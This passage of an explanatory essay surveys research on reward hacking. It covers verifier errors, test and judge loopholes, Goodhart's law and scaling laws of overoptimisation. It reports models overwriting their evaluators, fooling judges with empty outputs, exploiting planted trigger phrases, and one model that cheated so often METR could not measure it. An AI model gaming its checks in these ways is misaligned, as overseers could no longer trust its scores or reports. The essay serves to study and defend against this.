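C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

where A* is the advantage an answer would receive from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four answers to a question are right. With a perfect verifier, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1. A positive value therefore means that the phrase tends to go with right answers.

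They tested this on OLMo with about 60 training runs, each of which rewarded a different three-token phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. These four show the range of results:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
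| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first phrase came from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering. The second had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it did no harm. Presumably the model learned to add correctly before it had produced the phrase often enough to learn from it. As right answers became more common, the phrase became rarer. The last two phrases are natural parts of a correct calculation, so they spread along with right answers even when they were rare at first. Wrong answers containing them were then rewarded too, and accuracy stalled.

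The runs were shorter than the main ones, and 18 of them hit a time limit before finishing, but the general trend is still clear. A common trigger that goes with wrong answers causes collapse, a rare one tends to fade, and a trigger that goes with right answers causes a plateau.

The verifier's initial error rate does not capture most of the harm done by errors that follow a pattern. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, by accepting only those above the true value or only those below it, the initial error rate fell but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting them on both sides gives it no reason to prefer either.

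The pattern's reliability also matters. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it. Right answers then had an advantage again, because they earned 1 while wrong answers containing the word earned 0.5 on average.

The same error can also ruin one model and be harmless to another. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect.

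### Answer checkers mostly reject too much

Verifiers in actual use have systematic errors that nobody planted. In mathematics, the usual verifier is a set of rules that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, the rules can fail to recognise that 180 minutes equals 3 hours.

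How often a checker makes such mistakes depends heavily on its set-up. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four set-ups on the same correct answers, each rewritten in an equivalent form. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

These errors lowered accuracy by a few points. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once with the rules alone and once with a small language model rechecking every answer the rules rejected. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks peaked at 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the second check. In general science, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, the gap was 3.6 points. More training didn't close the gap in mathematics, so the false negatives did more than delay learning there.

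The problem may get worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

### Unit tests accept wrong programs

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs, so they can miss bugs that those inputs don't reveal. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks. Having a language model write extra tests does not easily solve this, because 61.9% of such tests in the same audit rejected the correct repair.

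One careful experiment found that leaky tests did little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

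The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as harmless. The gap also stayed below that limit when Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests. The share of false positives among rewarded answers didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained the models for twice as long. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they earned the same reward, so the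 update didn't favour either.

Egashira and colleagues' findings suggest why the leak stayed harmless. A word such as "python" earns a reward on every question, so the model can learn it as one habit, whereas an overlooked bug in one task usually earns no reward in another. Even within the task that produced the most lasting false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another.

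The result has limits beyond the small models and short training. Both versions gained only about 2 points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit Zhang gives, would be about a third of the gain. Among new tasks that had leaky tests of their own, the model trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, but a handful of tasks accounted for most of this difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other models.

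Models do exploit test-like checkers when one shortcut works on many tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model should find a general rule, but the checker only tests whether the rule gives the right label for each example. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250 of training.

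The most extreme cases occur when the learner can alter the verifier. Lehman and colleagues describe a run in which GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all the competing programs. Language models can learn similar behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator, eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

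Such cheating isn't inevitable. In another study, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A few bad examples can evidently make cheating common enough for training to reinforce it.

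### Model judges mostly accept too much

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, but it also tends to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. However, one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

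Text that contains no solution can also fool many judges. In one study, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters accepted such text 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Newer judges may do better than these older models, but the study found that larger judges weren't reliably safer.

Models can find these weaknesses during training without help. In one run, 94% of a model's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps, because the model learned to give outputs that contained no solution. Whether a model finds an error depends partly on chance and partly on the error itself. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that marked answers against rubrics, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Models tended to exploit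 biases sooner when the biases were more closely tied to the task.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how it will perform in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a model worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise more of the right answers that the rules had rejected, which raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable, and the model still learned to fool it during training. The rewards rose above GPT-4o's verdicts, and the model's accuracy peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when it was trained with the judge that hadn't been fine-tuned.

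The answers used to test a judge come from a model that hasn't yet adapted to it. Even without such adaptation, a judge's error rate can differ between models. One judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

### When cheating makes a model hard to measure

Exploitable errors also affect tests of finished models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

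The result depended on how METR scored those attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or uses a loophole as a failure. This gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the test is reliable.

According to R&D World, leaving the attempts out removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. We can't tell from the test whether training had rewarded the model for cheating, but training it on a score that counted these attempts as successes would have done so.

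### Which repairs work against which errors

Researchers have usually tested each repair against one kind of error. The following repairs have evidence from training runs:

| Repair | Error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks rejected answers | Rules reject right answers | Accuracy rises by 2.3 to 2.8 points |
| Fine-tune the judge on known exploits | Judge accepts empty answers | All eight collapses prevented |
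| Use a judge that gives only a verdict, without written reasoning | Judge accepts wrong answers | No exploitation in one experiment |
| Check that a rule still works when the puzzle is reworded | Logic checker accepts lists of labels | Reward stays close to the true score |
| Reduce rewards for answers with internal signs of cheating | Model overwrites its evaluator | Cheating falls from 99.9% to 24.9% |
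| Remove cheating from the example solutions | Model inherits cheating | Inherited cheating disappears |
| Use a perfect verifier on some steps | Planted false positives | Plateaus become delays |

The first repair needs the least extra computation. Huang and colleagues' version added 25.7% to training time, and Gupta and Joshi describe another that added only 6% to the time per step. But a second model that can overturn rejections can also introduce false positives, and the 6% version's developers didn't report how many it introduced.

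Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits fixes only the errors that someone has already found. It cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other outputs that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such panels in training.

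When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, the models improved late instead of plateauing, even though they usually kept producing the trigger. The imperfect verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned nothing from its steps and learned from the perfect verifier on the rest. This works only if the trigger can appear in a right answer, as "Certainly" can. The "python" habit replaced the arithmetic, and the researchers needed the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent a collapse.

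It may be possible to find the unit tests that accept the most wrong programs before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. In Zhang's experiment, however, replacing all the tests barely changed what the model could do, so the main benefit at that scale is a more accurate training score.

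Formulas that correct for known error rates can help with random errors and some format-related ones, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested them against an exploitable false positive. A correction based on an earlier error rate would presumably fail once the model had learned to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

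A repair can also leave the learner with a less obvious exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms began performing the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so many passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the population itself and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

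## When does optimising a proxy measure stop serving the real goal?

A score can be exact and free of bugs and still mislead a learner if it measures something other than the real goal. For example, a school that wants pupils to understand mathematics counts exam marks, and a video site that wants people to spend their time well counts minutes watched. Adding up the exam marks again doesn't fix the mismatch, because the total may already be correct.

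People usually call this problem Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. Taken literally, the law is too strong, because in the simplest case optimising a proxy harder always improves the real goal, though by less than the score suggests.

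### Real value plus independent error

Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its real value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of that score, so the chosen candidate's real value averages about 2.3. Choosing by real value instead would give an average of 3.24.

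Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If both parts follow bell curves, the share of an above-average score that is real is

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

This share is the same at every score, so selecting more strictly always helps. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. The arithmetic is the same as for the lucky winner of a noisy contest, except that measuring again can't reveal the error.

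*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a designer who knows the two variances can discount every score. But discounting every score by the same factor doesn't change which candidate wins. Discounting improves the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

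- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy differs from the goal, and selection favours the difference along with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising one may not raise the other.
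- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody deliberately games the proxy.

The bell-curve example is purely regressional. Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal and causal types with the length of a chatbot's answers. In the extremal case, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may score longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. In the causal case, informative answers merely happen to be long, so padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. They thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but the models in later studies that learned to overwrite their evaluators come closer to using them.

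### When a few errors are enormous

A bell curve almost never produces a very large error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, so an occasional error is far larger than the rest. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, produces an error above 10 about once in 4,800 draws. A bell curve with the same standard deviation does so about once in 10²³ draws.

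If the errors in the simple example follow this distribution and the real values still follow a bell curve, selection gives very different results:

| Candidates | Errors | Winner's proxy score | Winner's real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Bell curve | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Bell curve | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Heavy-tailed | about 8 | about 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | Heavy-tailed | about 81 | about 0.06 |

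When the proxy's error has heavy tails, the top-scoring candidate of a million is worth less than the top-scoring candidate of a thousand. A proxy score of 81 almost certainly comes from one huge error, so it is a very poor guide to the candidate's value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The error is independent of the goal, as in the regressional case, but the proxy fails only at the extremes, so this example doesn't fit neatly into one of the four categories.

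Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether the KL penalty protects against such errors. The penalty is proportional to the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of answer x and P(x) is the trained model's. The penalty assumes that a policy close to the starting model can't exploit the proxy very much.

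When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its proxy score while staying close to the starting model and without improving its answers much. In the example above, suppose the proxy overrates 1% of a policy's answers by more than 1,000, and the policy otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.17. If the proxy instead overrates one answer in 100,000 by more than a million, the average rises by the same 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The real value of the answers hardly changes in either case. With bell-curve errors, a gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 56, and half the gain is real.

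Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and they think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence will grow. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the real value, and the real value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty on divergence raises the average real value without limit.

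Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On text written by a Llama chat model, the rewards from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly like a bell curve. The researchers then used an automated attack to find inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from Llama but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out worse ones.

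Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe, because the error may depend on the real value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which real values follow a standard bell curve. Candidates with values between −1 and 1 get an error with a variance of 4, and all others get none. A proxy score of 6 is then about 300,000 times more likely to come from an ordinary candidate with a large error than from one whose real value is 6. Even unlimited selection therefore fails to find the exceptional candidates. Kwa and colleagues say the selected candidates' average value falls to 0 as selection gets harder, but the limit is in fact 1, because the ordinary candidates closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score.

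### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy may also ignore part of what the designer wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes draw on limited resources, so the robot can't increase all of them forever.

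Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1, below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

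The loss stops there because, under this constraint, the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worlds where sacrificing an attribute always frees more resources. It assumes that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that without the compactness condition, some incomplete proxies don't have this effect.

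The theorem therefore depends on trade-offs, because the omitted attributes wouldn't have to suffer if they didn't compete with the included ones. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the assumption holds, since each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of diversity hurts more. Gao and colleagues compare this case to extremal Goodhart, because the trade-off is worthwhile at first and becomes harmful only when the optimiser takes it too far.

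### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that a learner can always improve without making the real reward worse. They call a proxy unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the real reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans each room. But it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores an average of 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

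Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected real reward. They prove that when every random policy is available, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the real reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that gives some policies different values and isn't equivalent to the real reward.

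Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard. In the bell-curve example, the proxy puts a quarter of all random pairs in the wrong order, yet selecting by it helps on average, however strong the selection. A hackable proxy may do no harm if the learner never encounters the policies on which the two rewards disagree. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't predict how often hacking will happen.

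Limited resources help explain why the harm often comes late. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a geometric account of this by Karwowski and others. In a simple illustration of that account, a robot has up to ten hours to divide between two rooms. Each hour in the kitchen adds 1 to the real value and 2 to the proxy, while each hour in the bedroom adds 2 to the real value and 1 to the proxy. Starting from no work, gradient ascent on the proxy adds two kitchen hours for every bedroom hour, and both scores rise until the ten hours are used up, when the real value is 13.3. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving hours from the bedroom to the kitchen, which lowers the real value to 10 by the time all the hours are in the kitchen.

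### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model compared pairs of answers, and they used up to 90,000 of its comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

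They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, or about 147 answers, and return to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. This curve can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

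Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation before the decline and reached a higher peak. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

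Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors can't explain the decline, because the gold reward would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that the error and the real value aren't independent, since the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

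These results measure how far a small model departs from a larger gold model, so they can't show whether the gold model itself differs from what people want. KL divergence is also limited as a measure of distance. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

### How later work changed the picture

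Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits them well. But a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

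Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

Their simplified model draws each answer's true value from a bell curve. A divergence of K is roughly enough to choose the best of e^K answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve grows like √(2 log N), so the gain grows like √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so the gain can't exceed that from choosing the best of 2M. Beyond that point, allowing a larger divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow like log M.

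To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward each time. The peak grew as slowly as they had predicted. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to clearly distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In the formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

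In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs.

On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of four billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on Elo, a rating scale based on pairwise contests. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. This was lower than the 542 reached at the same step by a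 policy whose reasoning judge was untrained.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues' results are evidence against using held-out accuracy to predict robustness across different kinds of judge. These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

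### Stopping early, staying close and combining models

A trainer can stop when performance on the real goal peaks. In Raychev and colleagues' run, that would have kept a rating of 803 instead of 501. But the proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so the trainer needs to occasionally measure the real goal, or at least something closer to it. Early stopping also does not remove regressional losses, since even at the best stopping point the real gain is smaller than the proxy suggests.

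In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty was no better than early stopping. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not a measurably higher gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. For heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the reward so that a few huge scores don't dominate. This can distort the real goal if that is also heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

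Combining several reward models can reduce their errors. If five models have independent errors in the bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 by their average score is worth about 3.0 instead of 2.3. If half of each model's error variance is shared, it is worth only about 2.6, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.65. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and others (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

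Trainers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. If they do this k times at equally spaced distances, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

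### Conditions that keep a proxy harmless

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the outcome their theorem predicts. In one, the robot leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy also scores the remaining attributes as the person would, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard in practice because the designer may not know what the proxy omits.

The other way is for the person to keep changing the proxy, at each stage including the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality start out seven times as valuable by this measure as diversity and well-being. At 5 each, all four are equally valuable, and the person should stop the system or change the proxy. This method guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for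 the person to react. Combining the two methods, by changing only the most and least valuable attributes at each stage, leads to the best possible state.

Limiting the available policies can also provide a guarantee, though sometimes a narrow one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable when the only policies are a reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy. The proxy therefore can't wrongly rank its optimal policy above the reference, but the proof doesn't cover the policies a learner passes through before reaching that optimum.

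## Do the successes of neural networks and evolutionary search refute the argument?

If hill-climbing learners depend heavily on their scores, they should progress fastest on tasks where a program can check answers easily and correctly, and more slowly, or in ways that are harder to trust, on other tasks. Rapid and reliable progress with poor scores, or persistent failure with good ones, would count against the argument. The record mostly fits the prediction, but a learner can acquire broad abilities from a much cruder objective than Minsky's doubts would suggest.

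### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku is much faster to check than to solve, but a new diet that can be proposed in one sentence takes years to test. People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program beforehand.

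Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. Most of them guard against a failure that earlier sections described:

| Property | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The score is ill-defined |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | The learner gets too few readings to average out noise or to find a rare success |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | The same |
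| The check closely tracks quality | The score contains errors or measures a poor proxy |
| Solutions can be ranked | The score is flat |

The list is incomplete. A score can rank every solution and still lead a hill-climber away from the best one, as the trap functions do. A check can also track quality closely on ordinary answers but fail on the unusual ones a learner comes to produce.

Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Taken literally, this is too strong. It is easy to check whether a lock with a hundred switches is open, but a learner trying to open it can't tell whether one wrong setting is closer than another. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples to get a graded score, but this doesn't help if every mark is zero.

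His evidence also shows little about how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, likewise says that verifiability best predicts what neural networks can learn. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the learner must be able to start new attempts and make many of them.

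### AlphaEvolve

The clearest success for evolutionary search also depends on an automatic check. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) evolves computer programs using a language model instead of random mutation. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The system shows some of the better-scoring programs to the language model, asks for improved versions, then runs and scores each one.

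Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. According to the company, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

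*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports on AlphaEvolve's work on 67 problems and explains the system as a form of hill-climbing. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary hill-climber adds or removes one link at a time, while AlphaEvolve changes a program that generates the network. A short program can describe the best network, but many of the false peaks probably have no such short description, so a search among programs may avoid them.

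This is a different heuristic connection, which Minsky had left open as a remedy. He and Selfridge had worried that small changes to a program would usually break it. A language model can apply the rules of the programming language and take account of what the program is meant to do, so far more of its changes leave the program working.

In most of these experiments, each evolved program was itself a search method. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of fast tests.

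The choice of score made a large difference. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but it stays the same while two cylinders move closer and jumps only when they meet. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, with a continuous score based on distances. They found that AlphaEvolve works very well when a problem has a smooth score to climb and sometimes does poorly otherwise. They also think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a new insight.

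### What happened when the evaluator was loose

Georgiev and colleagues also saw a "cheating phenomenon". When an evaluator had a loophole, AlphaEvolve often found it. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but an evaluator may test this only at separate points. The function cos(2πx) would pass a test that used only whole numbers, where it equals 1, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

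*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that other users had similar trouble, with programs sometimes earning high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. The researchers then studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The mathematicians seldom knew at the start exactly how to specify what they wanted, and they revised their goals and constraints as the results came in.

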